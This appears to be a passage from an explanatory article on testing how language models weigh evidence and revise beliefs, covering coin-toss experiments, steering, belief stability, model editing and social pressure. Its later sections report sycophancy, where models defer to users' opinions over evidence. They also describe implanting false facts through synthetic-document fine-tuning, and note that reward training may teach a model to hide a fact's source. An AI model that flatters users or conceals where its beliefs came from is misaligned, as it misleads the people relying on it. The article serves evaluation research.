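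These differences can substantially change a model's estimate. Suppose a summary reports 16 heads in 64 tosses, and then 12 of the next 16 land heads. Ignoring the prior, the new estimate should be (64 × 0.25 + 16 × 0.75)/80, or 0.35. A model that gives the summary a weight of 151 would estimate 0.30, barely above the original 0.25 despite the new heads. A model that gives it a weight of 9 would estimate 0.57 because it largely discounts the earlier tosses.

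Larger models don't weigh the evidence more accurately. On average, the weights are off by a factor of 2.1 in the six local models and 2.5 in the three largest. The pattern of errors does change with size. When asked about the next toss, the three largest models give a record and its summary almost the same weight, but they value both at only 21 to 32 tosses.

An average weight can also combine two different kinds of answer. After a summary and new tosses, Qwen3-235B repeated the old proportion in 74% of its answers to the expected-count question, and Qwen3.5-122B did so in 36%. If half of a model's answers repeat the old proportion and the other half combine all the tosses correctly, the fitted weight is 146 tosses, although no single answer gives the old evidence that weight. Reporting the spread of answers alongside the weight would show whether a model's estimate changes too little each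 time or sometimes doesn't change at all.

The number of tosses stated in a summary has little effect on how much weight the smaller models give it. Going from 8 tosses to 64 should multiply the weight by eight, but under the next-toss question it multiplied it by 0.8 to 1.7. Qwen3.8-27B overreacted to the same increase under the expected-count question, multiplying the weight by about fifteen.

### How the question and the layout change the weight

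Both questions about the coin have the same correct answer, but the weight a model gives the same belief can depend heavily on which question it is asked. This is clearest for reported rates. Llama-3.1-8B kept a reported rate whatever the new tosses were under the expected-count question, but gave the same report a weight of 54 tosses under the next-toss question. From the expected-count question to the next-toss question, the weight fell from 288 tosses to 10 in Qwen3-8B and from 77 to 5.5 in Qwen3-32B. Even when the probability was given as an instruction, four of the six local models revised it under the next-toss question, while none did under the expected-count question.

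Only Qwen3-32B treated sources roughly as an ideal observer would. It gave less weight to an unreliable source from the start, and after new tosses it kept 45% of that source's report, compared with 83% of a reliable source's. This result holds only for the expected-count question, so a tester who reports that a model "trusts its sources too much" should say which question produced the finding.

The layout of the text also matters. Li and colleagues put sixteen new tosses either on a new line, labelled as new observations, or on the same line, straight after the old record. An ideal observer who had seen 64 old tosses would respond to the new ones with a slope of 0.20 in both cases. The table shows the slopes for next-token predictions.

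| Model | New tosses on a new line | New tosses on the same line |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.71 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.76 | 0.18 |

Adding a line break and a short label made Llama-3.1-8B give too much weight to new tosses that it had otherwise ignored. Writing the new tosses as a count also roughly doubled their effect on the estimates compared with listing them one by one. A revision test that compares two memory formats should therefore use the same layout for the new information in both, so that differences in layout don't affect the comparison.

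### Steered beliefs under new evidence

Steering vectors raise the same question as summaries, because engineers usually judge them by the answer they produce. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, had compared steering with evidence in the prompt before. They showed Llama-3.1-8B between 0 and 128 examples of answers that fit a certain personality, such as a psychopathic one, and steered the model towards or away from that personality at the same time. Then they measured how likely it was to answer a new yes-or-no question in character. A short formula described the results:

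log-odds of answering in character = b + k·g + γ·N^(1−α)

Here b is the model's starting preference, g is the strength of the steering, k is the effect of each unit of steering, and N is the number of examples. The numbers γ and α describe how examples add up. When α is above zero, later examples count for less than earlier ones. In this formula, steering works like a change in the prior, examples work like evidence, and the two effects add. Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on data they had held back, and its predictions correlated with the model's behaviour at 0.98. It worked about as well in a model with 70 billion parameters. However, the formula describes averages, and it fails under very strong steering, where the answers move towards chance.

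The formula implies that two states giving the same answer can respond differently to new examples. If γ = 1 and α = 0.5, N examples add √N to the log-odds. Sixteen examples therefore add 4, and a steering vector can add 4 without any examples, so both states give the same answer. Nine new examples then add √25 − √16 = 1 to the first state's log-odds and √9 = 3 to the second's. The steered state is easier to move because early examples add more than later ones, and it had no examples before these nine.

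In these experiments the vector stayed in place while the model read the examples. Li and colleagues tried this with coins and also found a shift in log-odds that new tosses didn't remove, at least in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.8-27B. In their main experiment, they instead took the average difference in activations between records with 75% and 25% heads and added it only once, at the last 4 or 16 positions of a record of sixteen tosses. The model then read new tosses without the vector.

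Sixteen new tosses nearly erased the effect of this one-time steering in Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen3-8B, at most 24% of the steered difference survived, compared with 43% for real records. In Qwen3.8-27B, steering at sixteen positions left 40%, compared with 29% for real records. In all three models, the new tosses changed the prediction as much as they did after a real record, so the steered difference shrank because the steered content faded, not because steering had made the models more responsive to evidence.

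Unlike the other models, Qwen3.8-27B carries forward a running internal state in three out of four of its layers instead of looking back over all the earlier text, which may be why the steering lasts. Li and colleagues can't tell whether this design or the model's being newer than the rest is responsible, because it is the only model of this kind whose activations they changed.

They also tried to steer the evidence weight directly, without success. They added the average difference between the activations for records of 64 and 8 tosses, which should contain whatever marks a record as long, to a short record. The short record's weight stayed at 3 to 5 tosses in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 17 for the long one, and at 2 to 3 in Qwen3.8-27B, compared with 21. (These weights come from next-token predictions, so they differ from those in the table of nine models.) Copying activations from the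 end of a long record into a short one also failed. In Qwen3.8-27B the weight after copying was about 2, the same as after a sham copy.

### When the model writes down the counts

All the results so far come from direct answers. When Li and colleagues let three of the models reason in writing first, the errors in weight nearly disappeared. In direct answers to the next-toss question, Qwen3-32B, Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.8-27B treated 64 tosses as worth 17 to 30 tosses when given as a record and 16 to 107 when given as a summary. After reasoning, they treated the 64 tosses as worth 58 to 67 in either form.

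In 94 to 99% of cases, the models' written reasoning after new tosses arrived shows them counting the old heads or copying the count from the summary, adding the new heads, and dividing by the total. Their answers followed the written count even when that count was wrong. In one case, Qwen3-32B counted 26 heads in a record that contained 27 and answered 41% instead of 42%. In 179 of the 183 cases where a miscount led to a different answer from the correct count, Qwen3.8-27B gave the answer that followed from its own count.

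Li and colleagues also tested three proprietary models, GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5. The researchers could read only these models' replies, so they used a different prompt, in which the user asks the question and the model answers with a whole number. The table includes two open models tested with the same prompt.

| Model | Record, expected count | Summary, expected count | Record, next toss | Summary, next toss |
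|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 45 | 57 | 30 | 23 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18 | 103 | 16 | 44 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 67 | 49 | 72 | 39 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 59 | 59 | 58 | 64 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66 | 66 | 66 | 66 |

Changing only the prompt changed how much weight the open models gave to the evidence. Qwen3-235B gave a record and its summary nearly equal weight under the next-toss question, but here it gave the summary 2.7 times as much weight as the record.

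Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 came close to the correct value throughout. GPT-6 Sol gave the record about the right value but undervalued the summary, which should be easier because it already contains the counts. Claude Opus 5.5 can't run without reasoning, and it used reasoning tokens on 98% of the prompts, so its result fits the finding about written counts. The other two ran with reasoning switched off, though Gemini still used some reasoning tokens on 5% of the prompts. Nobody outside the companies can tell what computation these two models do before they reply.

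The claim that size doesn't close the gap holds for nine open models that answer directly. It can't be generalized to the strongest current systems, because two of them passed this test.

### Do the models keep a count?

Li and colleagues propose that the open models hold an answer but not the evidence for it. Each time someone asks, the model rereads the text and estimates again, and the strength of its belief depends on the evidence it recovers. This would explain why the question and the layout matter so much, since they change what the model looks at. It would also explain why new tosses erase one-time steering in two models, since the text contains no tosses that support the steered answer. When the model has written a total into the text, it can reread that total.

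To test the idea, they hid part of a record from Llama-3.1-8B. The model processed all 64 tosses as usual, but everything after the record, including the question, could attend only to the last 16. If the activations for those 16 tosses had held a running count, the hidden tosses should still have affected the prediction. Instead, the prediction kept 34% of its dependence on the record, and the weight fell to 29% of its value, or about 4 tosses.

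This is good evidence against a running count at the end of the record, at least in one model, but not against every kind of stored weight, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, because content and weight fell together. The failed attempts to copy or steer the weight are also limited. They covered only a few positions and layers, and the information could be elsewhere or in a form that adding a vector can't reproduce. The Qwen3.8-27B result also fits the proposal poorly, because the model's steered answer lasted even though no tosses supported it either.

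Forgetting would be a simpler explanation, but it doesn't fit all the results. It should favour the newest tosses wherever they appear, yet the models nearly ignored new tosses that continued the old line. It also can't explain why a summary of 64 tosses would be worth 151. It does fit earlier coin-flip studies, which found that models discount old tosses. If each new toss reduced the influence of all earlier ones by 3%, a record of 64 would be worth about 22 against sixteen new tosses, close to many of the values in the table.

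A better test of an explanation is whether it predicts new results. Li and colleagues derived seven predictions from the three smallest models. They fixed these predictions and the criteria for success the day before they ran the first of the three larger local models. Checking each prediction on each larger model made 21 checks. Eight succeeded, six failed, and seven could not be carried out, for instance because a model gave no usable readout.

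Most of the successful predictions were about which factors influence the weight, and most of the failed ones were about how they influence it. As predicted, a reported rate had less weight under the next-toss question in all three models, and matched records and summaries had different weights in two of them. The weight of a summary was predicted to grow more slowly than its stated count, but in Qwen3.8-27B it grew faster, and in Qwen3-32B the estimate was too uncertain to tell, which counted as a failure. Sixteen tosses were also predicted to erase the steering in Qwen3.8-27B, but they didn't.

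One of the successful predictions is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it allowed for a difference in either direction. The record moved Qwen3.8-27B's answers further than the summary did, the opposite of the result in the smaller models. The rereading account seems right that the form of the evidence and the question matter, but testers can't yet use it to predict which form a given model will overvalue, so they have to measure each model separately.

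Results from the coin task are unusually easy to interpret because the prompt says that the probability of heads is fixed, so a change in the coin can't justify a strong reaction to new tosses. But a row of 64 letters is an odd kind of evidence, and models read it badly. When asked to count the heads, the three larger local models were right for only 5 to 13% of the records. Some of the low weights may therefore reflect trouble with long strings of letters, and models might weigh 64 customer complaints better or worse.

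A coin also has only one unknown number, and every toss bears on it equally. Evidence weight can't describe a belief that rests on two witnesses, one of whom turns out to be lying. Li and colleagues did not test beliefs that come from training instead of the prompt. They suggest fine-tuning one model on examples that look like evidence and another directly on the resulting probability, then checking whether the two models revise that probability at the same rate.

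### What a memory summary needs

The results suggest that a model using a memory system needs to calculate with the counts in a summary as well as read them. It can do this in its reasoning or with a software tool that adds the new cases to the old.

With that step in place, a summary can work better than the full record. After reasoning, the three open models gave the answer that followed from the true counts in 94 to 99% of cases when given a summary of 64 tosses, but in only 64 to 79% when they had to count the tosses themselves. Counting also took 2.3 to 2.8 times as many tokens. Compaction therefore doesn't have to make later revisions worse, as long as the summary keeps the right numbers and its counts are correct.

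When the models reasoned about a reported rate and then saw new tosses, they differed in how they used the report. Qwen3.8-27B most often ignored it and used only the tosses. Qwen3-32B most often worked out the probability that the source was right. Qwen3.5-122B mixed the report with the tosses, weighting the report by the source's accuracy, about as often as it ignored the report. Most of what an assistant remembers has no such numbers, but a model could still treat a note such as "a colleague says the supplier usually delivers late" in any of these ways. To find out what a particular model will do, a designer can give one copy the full conversation and another the note, check that both expect the next delivery to be late, and then add the same five punctual deliveries to each.

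## Testing whether a belief is tied to the model's other beliefs

Most facts bear on many others. Someone who learns that a colleague has moved from the Lyon office to the Tokyo office should also change her belief about his time zone and keep her belief about his birthday. Testers who ask only where he works won't find out whether she has done either. They can also check whether a belief stays probable alongside the other things the model accepts or leaves open, or change one belief and see what happens to those that depend on it.

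### Equally probable beliefs with different support

Nina and Omar both give a probability of 0.80 that a restaurant is open tonight, and both think there is a 0.30 chance that today is a local holiday. Omar thinks the restaurant ignores holidays, so supposing that it is one leaves him at 0.80. Nina thinks it usually closes, so the same supposition takes her down to 0.40. (If she could rule out the holiday, she would go up to 0.97.)

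According to the Lockean thesis, a common view, an agent believes whatever she considers probable enough. With a threshold of 0.75, Nina and Omar both believe that the restaurant is open. Neither rules out a holiday, because they give "no holiday" a probability of only 0.70. Leitgeb's stability theory also requires the probability of a belief to stay above the threshold given any statement that the agent doesn't rule out. Given a holiday, Omar's probability that the restaurant is open stays above 0.75, but Nina's doesn't, so her belief is unstable.

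Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, turn this condition into a score. Leitgeb's condition fails as soon as one statement pushes the belief below the threshold, even if a thousand others leave it alone, so they measure a share instead:

stability of P = number of non-rejected statements x with P(P given x) above the threshold / number of all non-rejected statements x

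The count leaves out P itself. If there are ten such statements and the belief stays above the threshold under seven of them, its stability is 0.7.

### Reading stability from activations

To find out what a model accepts, Dies and colleagues trained a probe to sort statements into "true", "false" and "neither". The training examples for "neither" are about invented things, such as the city of Norminsk, on which a model should have no opinion. A statement counts as a belief if the probe classifies it as true, and as non-rejected if the probe classifies it as true or neither. The threshold is the lowest probability of "true" that the probe gives to any of the model's beliefs. They then combined each belief P with every non-rejected statement x in a sentence of the form "Given x, P", and used a second probe to estimate the probability that this sentence is true.

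Dies and colleagues tested 12 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on statements about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. In the median model, average stability was 0.88 for cities, 0.71 for medicines and 0.74 for words. A belief's probability explained only 46%, 39% and 47% of the variation in its stability. Some of the remaining variation must be measurement noise, but probably not all of it. Beliefs that were unusually stable for their probability in one model tended to be so in other models too, with median correlations of 0.23 to 0.31. The researchers acknowledge that using the same statements and method for every model could also produce this agreement.

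The researchers also checked whether stability predicts behaviour. They paired beliefs that had similar probabilities but different stability, asked the model whether each was true, and challenged its answer three times with messages such as "I'm not convinced. Can you think it over one more time?" In 30 of the 36 combinations of model and domain, the probability of the first answer changed more, on average, for the less stable beliefs. If stability were unrelated to the size of the change and the 36 results were independent, 30 or more would come out this way about once in 29,000 tries. The results aren't fully independent, though, because the models judged the same pool of statements.

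The differences were small, though, with medians of 0.011, 0.026 and 0.022 in the three domains, and only 11 of the 36 confidence intervals lay entirely above zero. The measure also ignores direction, so it treats a model that becomes surer of its answer under challenge the same as one that becomes less sure. Because the messages express doubt without giving any evidence, the experiment tests how well a model resists pressure, not how it weighs new information.

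### What else could lower a stability score

The labels used to train the second probe make the scores hard to interpret. If x is true or neither, "Given x, P" gets the same label as P, and if x is false, it gets "neither". By this rule, "Given that Surat is in India, Oslo is in Norway" is labeled true, although Surat has nothing to do with Oslo. The rule assigns "true" to every pair that enters the score, because P is always something the model accepts and x is never something it rejects. A second probe that confidently followed the rule, and agreed with the first probe about x and P, would therefore give every belief a stability of 1. Lower scores come from departures from the rule, some of which may reflect a real tension between two beliefs, while others may come from sentences that are hard to classify.

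Most pairs also combine statements about different cities, medicines or words. An ideal reasoner's belief about Oslo wouldn't change on learning where Surat is, so nearly all her beliefs would have a stability close to 1. The average of 0.71 for medicines means that, on average, a belief fell below the threshold when paired with 29% of the other statements, most of which were probably irrelevant. This looks more like over-revision than like Nina's doubt about holidays. Reporting separate scores for relevant and irrelevant statements would show how much is over-revision and how much is doubt like Nina's.

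The numbers also depend on the method. With three classes, the threshold can be as low as about one third, and a single borderline belief sets it for all the others. When Dies and colleagues instead estimated the conditional probabilities from sentences of the form "x and P", the beliefs ranked in a similar order, but most scores moved towards 1. One of their two alternative probes gave weaker results. They conclude that the ranking of beliefs is more reliable than the absolute scores.

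A sentence beginning with "Given x" also makes the model suppose x, which is different from learning it. To test learning, a tester could present x as a report from a reliable source and then ask for the probability of P. Even then, high stability wouldn't always be good. As Dies and colleagues point out, a false belief that survives all counterevidence would be very stable.

### Changing one fact and checking what follows

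*Model editing* means changing a model's weights so that it gives a new answer to a particular question. Unlike a steering vector, an edit persists in every later conversation. An engineer might edit a model trained before Lionel Messi left Paris Saint-Germain so that it names Inter Miami as his team. The usual tests checked that the model also gave the new answer when the question was reworded, and that its answers to unrelated questions stayed the same.

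In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) argued that testers should also check the new fact's consequences, which they call *ripple effects*. When Messi joined a new team, for instance, the league he plays in and the country he lives in changed too. Their benchmark has about 5,000 edits and six kinds of question. Some edits are real and others are made up, such as one that gives the musician Prince an additional sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

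| What the question tests | Example | Should the edit change the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Logical consequences | Who is a sibling of Nicholas Carminowe? | Yes |
| Facts about the new sibling | What are the professions of Prince's siblings? | Yes |
| Indirect descriptions of Prince | Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Yes |
| Other names for Prince | Who are the siblings of Prince Roger Nelson? | Yes |
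| Earlier answers that remain true | Is Tyka Nelson a sibling of Prince? | No |
| Other facts about Prince | Who is Prince's mother? | No |

The first four rows are revise items and the last two are hold items. The three editing methods in the experiment were good at changing the edited fact but did poorly on most of the six kinds of question. Larger models handled the ripple effects better. Stating the new fact in the prompt, without changing the weights, gave the best results but still led to many errors. The models date from 2023 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) shows that ripple effects were still a research topic.

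The last row of the table is open to dispute. Siblings usually share a mother, so a model that believes Nicholas Carminowe and Prince have different mothers can respond to the edit by changing Nicholas's mother, changing Prince's, or concluding that the two are half-brothers. The benchmark requires Prince's mother to stay the same, but the edit doesn't determine which response is correct.

### Why the right consequences are hard to specify

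Hase and colleagues describe this as a general problem with model editing. If a model is edited to say that Obama and Trudeau are compatriots, both could be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else, and there is no agreed way to assign probabilities to these possibilities. Many consequences of an edit are also only probable. A model edited to say that a newly discovered species is a vertebrate should also change the probability it assigns to the species being venomous, but even biologists might disagree about by how much.

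Edits also lack context. The sentence "The Space Needle is in London" could correct a mistake, report that someone has moved the tower, or be a lie, and each would call for different changes to the model's other beliefs. Most benchmarks replace true facts with false ones, whereas engineers usually want to fix errors. Hase and colleagues cite earlier evidence that making a model accept a falsehood is easier than correcting its mistakes, so success on these benchmarks may not carry over to correcting errors.

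### An edited model and an ideal observer

To get an exact answer key, Hase and colleagues created a simplified world in which they knew how facts depend on each other. They took names and facts from Wikidata, a public database, and made some facts depend on others. For example, a person's occupation depended partly on where they had studied. They then generated a text of 204 million tokens about 100,000 such facts, including some contradictory sentences, and trained a small model with 83 million parameters only on this text.

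The ideal observer learns from the same text by counting. Like Ann and Ben, it starts with one imaginary observation of each possible answer. For a fact that depends on another, it takes a weighted average:

P(occupation) = sum over all schools of P(occupation given school) × P(school)

Suppose the observer is 90% sure that Arthur Green went to an architecture school, where 70% of graduates become architects, and thinks there is a 10% chance that he went to a drama school, where 5% do. The probability that he is an architect is then 0.90 × 0.70 + 0.10 × 0.05, or about 0.64. If an edit raises the probability that he went to the drama school to 95%, the probability that he is an architect should fall to 0.05 × 0.70 + 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.08.

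The observer also needs to know how strong the new evidence is. Hase and colleagues count each edit as either 1,000 observations or the smallest number of observations that makes the new fact at least 95% probable. This sets in advance how much the edit should outweigh the old text, which ordinary editing benchmarks don't specify.

They then edited the trained model by fine-tuning a small part of its weights. The table shows the cases where the edit should also change the answer about a dependent fact, such as the occupation. An answer is correct if it matches the one the observer finds most probable at that point. The error is the average distance between the model's probability and the observer's.

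| | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Edited fact, correct answers | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Dependent fact, correct answers | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| Edited fact, error in probability | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Dependent fact, error in probability | 0.34 | 0.59 |

The model always gave the new answer when asked about the edited fact, but it almost never inferred what followed from it. In the example, it would say that Arthur went to drama school and still call him an architect. This is inertia in a belief that nobody edited, so asking only about the edited fact can't detect it. Averaging over all the edits also hides most of it, because many edits don't change the correct answer to the dependent question. Across the whole test set, accuracy on dependent facts fell only from 0.93 to 0.76.

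The edit didn't change even the edited fact consistently. The model could complete "Arthur Green educated at" with the new school without rating the completed sentence as true. The average mismatch between these two measures of the same belief grew from 0.38 to 0.53 in the cases shown in the table. The model's answers about sentences with "and", "or" and "not" were already inconsistent before the edit and hardly changed, so those errors aren't evidence against editing.

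It is less clear that the model failed to revise a connected belief, because it may never have connected the two facts. It could have memorised Arthur's occupation separately from his school and still have scored 0.97 before the edit. Researchers could check whether the model had learned the connection by introducing new people by their school alone and asking for their likely occupation. If it hadn't, no edit to Arthur's school could have led it to infer a different occupation. Hase and colleagues accept that a larger model might do better, and they tested only one editing method.

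### Implanted facts in use and under attack

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested more distant consequences in a much larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. They implanted 24 false facts, for example that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F, and compared three ways of doing it:

- *Prompting* puts a persuasive description of the fact in the model's instructions. They wrote 20 versions for each fact and used the one that worked best.
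- *AlphaEdit* changes selected weights to link a subject to a new answer.
- *Synthetic document fine-tuning* trains the model on invented articles, textbooks and other texts that treat the fact as true. They used 40,000 of these for each fact, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages.

For each fact, they first wrote a several-paragraph description of a world where it is true. This partly avoids the problem of underspecified edits. For instance, if the fact were that gravity follows an inverse cube law, the description could state whether a year would still be the same length.

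Slocum and colleagues then measured what they call *belief depth* in three ways. To see whether a model used the fact, they gave it tasks that never mentioned it, such as writing the software for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance costs, which depend on temperature because hotter ovens wear out sooner. Asking "At what temperature do people bake cakes?" would not have distinguished a model that had taken in the fact from one that could only repeat it. The prompted and fine-tuned models mostly used the false temperature in these tasks, while the AlphaEdit models generally didn't.

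The second measure was whether the model kept the belief when challenged. In one version, the instructions told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. In another, a second model argued against the belief for four turns. The prompted models often gave up the belief. The fine-tuned models mostly kept it, unless it was obviously false, and sometimes tried to persuade the other model. Longer reasoning also made little difference. One fine-tuned model, Qwen3-32B, recalled in its reasoning that 350°F was common advice and still recommended 450°F.

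The same model's belief could also depend on the task. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to find the error in a text. Anyone who tested the model on only one of these tasks would have reached the wrong conclusion about the other.

As a third measure, Slocum and colleagues used probes to check whether the activations for an implanted fact looked like those for a true statement. Ordinary truth probes classified most facts implanted by prompting or fine-tuning as true, although the model gave up the prompted ones in debate. A stricter probe, trained to pick out implanted falsehoods, still detected most of them. It missed only the most plausible ones implanted by fine-tuning, which were all about recent events. Detection doesn't necessarily mean that the model disbelieves the fact. The invented documents contained more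 words expressing surprise than ordinary text does, and the probe may have picked up a trace of that wording.

Belief depth is different from good revision. The opponent in the debate pointed out real contradictions, so a model that stuck to 450°F may have ignored good reasons to change its mind. But 40,000 documents agreed on that temperature, and a few objections from a stranger might not outweigh them. The debate shows how firmly the model holds the belief, but judging whether the model should give it up requires a standard for how strong the evidence is on each side.

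### One model for many implanted facts

Fine-tuning a separate model for every fact takes a lot of compute. In the follow-up *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained a single model on documents about thousands of false facts, with each document preceded by its fact in a marked part of the prompt. They then put a new fact there and checked whether the model treated it as something it knew. An answer counted only if it agreed with the fact and never mentioned the prompt as its source. On simple questions about new facts, Qwen3-8B's answers met both conditions 9% of the time before training, 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000.

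In tests of indirect consequences and rough estimates, this model did almost as well as models fine-tuned on a single fact, except on events after its training data ended. But it abandoned the fact clearly more often than those models when a user twice insisted that the fact was wrong. As in the experiments by Slocum and colleagues, the results for using a belief differed from the results for defending it, so a tester has to measure the two separately.

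Implanting a single fact by fine-tuning also made models worse at telling real things from invented ones. Sutradhar and Roger tested this by asking models whether various people, places and things were real or fictional. The model trained on many facts kept most of this ability. Questions about the implanted fact wouldn't reveal such widespread damage, and hold items about neighbouring facts, such as Prince's mother, could easily miss it too.

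They also tried reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for following the fact without mentioning the prompt. This raised its scores on several tests, but they warn that the scores are harder to trust because the model may have learned to hide where the fact came from without believing it any more than before. To check, they translated the model's activations into words and looked for ones such as "false" and "wrong". These words came up about as rarely for the implanted facts as for true ones. This supports the view that the model believed the implanted facts, though a model could also go along with a fact without representing it as false in a form that the translation detects.

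Counting any mention of the source as a failure makes sense for researchers who want a fact to pass for ordinary knowledge, but it is less suitable for a revision test. A model that can trace a claim to a particular document can identify which claim to drop if the document turns out to be a forgery. A tester could add a restore item for this. After the model has used an implanted baking temperature to plan a bakery's budget, a new message would explain that the source was a hoax. The model should then go back to 350°F and recalculate the budget.

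## Separating evidence from social pressure

A model responds to evidence when it drops a false baking temperature after learning that the source was a hoax. But models also change their answers when a user only asks "are you sure?", which gives them no new evidence. In their 2023 FlipFlop experiment, Laban and colleagues found that such challenges lowered models' accuracy. Sharma and colleagues, also in 2023, documented *sycophancy*, a tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. A likely cause is that human raters preferred agreeable answers during training.

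These early results do not show how much of the change is a mistake. A user who objects may know something the model doesn't, and users could not correct a model that ignored every objection.

### When giving way is rational

Suppose a model has a credence of 0.70 in its answer to a question with two options. A source that is right 80% of the time then names the other option. By Bayes' rule, the credence should fall to

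(0.70 × 0.2) / (0.70 × 0.2 + 0.30 × 0.8) = 0.14/0.38 = 0.37,

so the model ought to switch. If the source had agreed, the credence should have risen to 0.90. With two options and a source whose errors are independent of the model's, a model should switch exactly when the source is more reliable than its own credence is high.

The question "Are you sure?" can be evidence that an answer is wrong. If users ask it after 30% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, a model with a credence of 0.70 in its answer should lower that credence to 0.07/0.16, or 0.44. A model that changes its answer may therefore have learned, correctly, that people question wrong answers more often. A tester can rule this out by telling the model that the same question follows every answer, right or wrong. The question then carries no information about whether the answer is right, so any remaining change has another cause.

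### Crossing evidence with pressure

A tester can separate the effects of evidence and social pressure by varying them independently. For example, a crate is in either the North or the South warehouse. The prompt says that 70% of such crates go to North, and the model answers "North" with a probability of 0.70. The prompt also describes a scanner and says that the person replying knows nothing about the crate except what the scanner shows. That person objects to every answer.

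| What varies | Versions of the reply or the prompt |
|---|---|
| Evidence | The reply reports a scan that puts the crate in South, or only says that the model is wrong |
| Stated reliability | The scanner is right 80% of the time, or 50% |
| Tone | Polite or angry |
| Authority | The speaker manages the warehouse, or started there yesterday |

We use every combination, which gives sixteen versions. The answer should fall to 0.37 in the four that report a scan from the better scanner and stay at 0.70 in the other twelve. The 50% scanner is especially useful because its report has the same wording and length as the better scanner's but contains no evidence. BeliefTrack's confident assertions and appeals to time pressure also lacked evidence, but BeliefTrack had no matching messages with the same wording and real evidence.

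Authority needs the most care because a manager usually knows more than a trainee, so a model that gives the manager's opinion more weight may be reasoning well. If the prompt makes clear that both know only what the scanner shows, the job title is no longer evidence, and any effect it has on the model's answer is deference.

Comparison with the stripped version can change the diagnosis. If a model falls from 0.70 to 0.30 after an angry report from the 80% scanner, it has made 122% of the required change in log-odds, a mild overreaction. But suppose the same angry report from the 50% scanner takes the model down to 0.50. Subtracting that change leaves 61% of the required one, so the model underweighted the scan and the anger caused the rest of the change. This subtraction assumes that the effects of tone and evidence add up in log-odds. The crossed design can test that assumption by showing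 whether anger has the same effect with and without a scan.

All of these items start from a sensible answer, so a model that rarely changes its answer would do well on most of them. The test also needs items on which the first answer is wrong and the reply contains good evidence against it. The questions a model gets wrong are usually harder for it, so it may start out less confident and change its answer more easily. Testers should therefore compare right and wrong first answers that have similar starting credences. A bare challenge can also lead a model to recheck its work and find a real mistake. Asking the question again neutrally shows how often that happens without pressure.

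As with inertia and over-revision, a test of pressure needs separate rates for stubbornness and compliance. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) used posts from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their views. They paired 3,016 replies that had changed the poster's view with replies to the same posts that had not. They then asked eight models to play the original poster and say whether each reply changed the poster's view. The models' answers differed from the posters' actual reactions in 41 to 46% of cases. But GLM-4.7 rejected 62% of the successful replies and accepted 27% of the unsuccessful ones, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rejected 16% and accepted 75%.

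These models also gave more weight than the posters did to signs of credibility, and less weight to appeals to emotion. Neither difference is necessarily a fault, because the forum records what persuaded people, which may not be what should have persuaded them.

### The user's opinion and someone else's

*BASIL* (Atwell et al., 2025) separates deference to the user from the information in an opinion by varying who holds the opinion. A model estimates the probability of an outcome given some evidence. In one version of the prompt nobody has an opinion, in another a person with a common first name believes that the outcome will occur, and in a third the user believes it. If an opinion matters only as information, the named person's should change the model's estimate about as much as the user's.

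The outcomes came from three tasks: judging whether an action is morally acceptable, judging whether behaviour fits a culture's norms, and predicting how a conversation will end. The table shows the average shift in log-odds towards the stated opinion when the models gave a probability directly.

| Model | Stranger's opinion, compared with none | User's opinion, compared with stranger's | User's opinion, compared with none |
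|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

A shift of 1.16 moves a starting point of 0.50 to 0.76, and a shift of 0.07 moves it to 0.52. The user's opinion had a larger effect than the stranger's in every model, but the size of the difference varied widely. About four fifths of GPT-4o mini's shift also occurred when the opinion was a stranger's, but a test that compared only the last column would still rank it as more sycophantic than Phi-4.

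Here too, the result depends on how the model's estimate is read out. When Atwell and colleagues averaged five sampled estimates instead, the extra effect of the user's opinion in Llama 3.2 1B fell from 1.16 to 0.35.

The stranger is a good but imperfect control, because a user who describes a conversation may know more about it than someone called Emma, whose relation to the case is unclear. Stating that both have read the same text would remove this difference.

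*BASIL* also measures whether a user's opinion moves the model closer to Bayes' rule or further from it. The Bayesian answer is calculated from the model's own prior and likelihoods, so the test doesn't need true answers. The error grew when the model had already moved too far and the user's opinion pushed it further, but usually shrank when the model had not moved far enough. For GPT-4o mini, the error rose by 0.097 in the first kind of case and fell by 0.104 in the second, and the average over all cases changed by only −0.012. Someone who looked only at the average would conclude that the user's opinion did no harm.

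The first half of that result is true by arithmetic, because an estimate that is too high and then rises must end up further from the standard. The second half is more useful because it warns that a shift toward the user's opinion can look like better reasoning. If Bayes' rule requires 0.63 and a model that updates too little gives 0.50, a shift to 0.60 to please the user reduces the error. Atwell and colleagues call this a compensatory distortion. Their standard also stays the same whether or not the prompt contains an opinion, so it gives the opinion no weight as evidence and would penalize a model for reasonably learning from a well-informed user.

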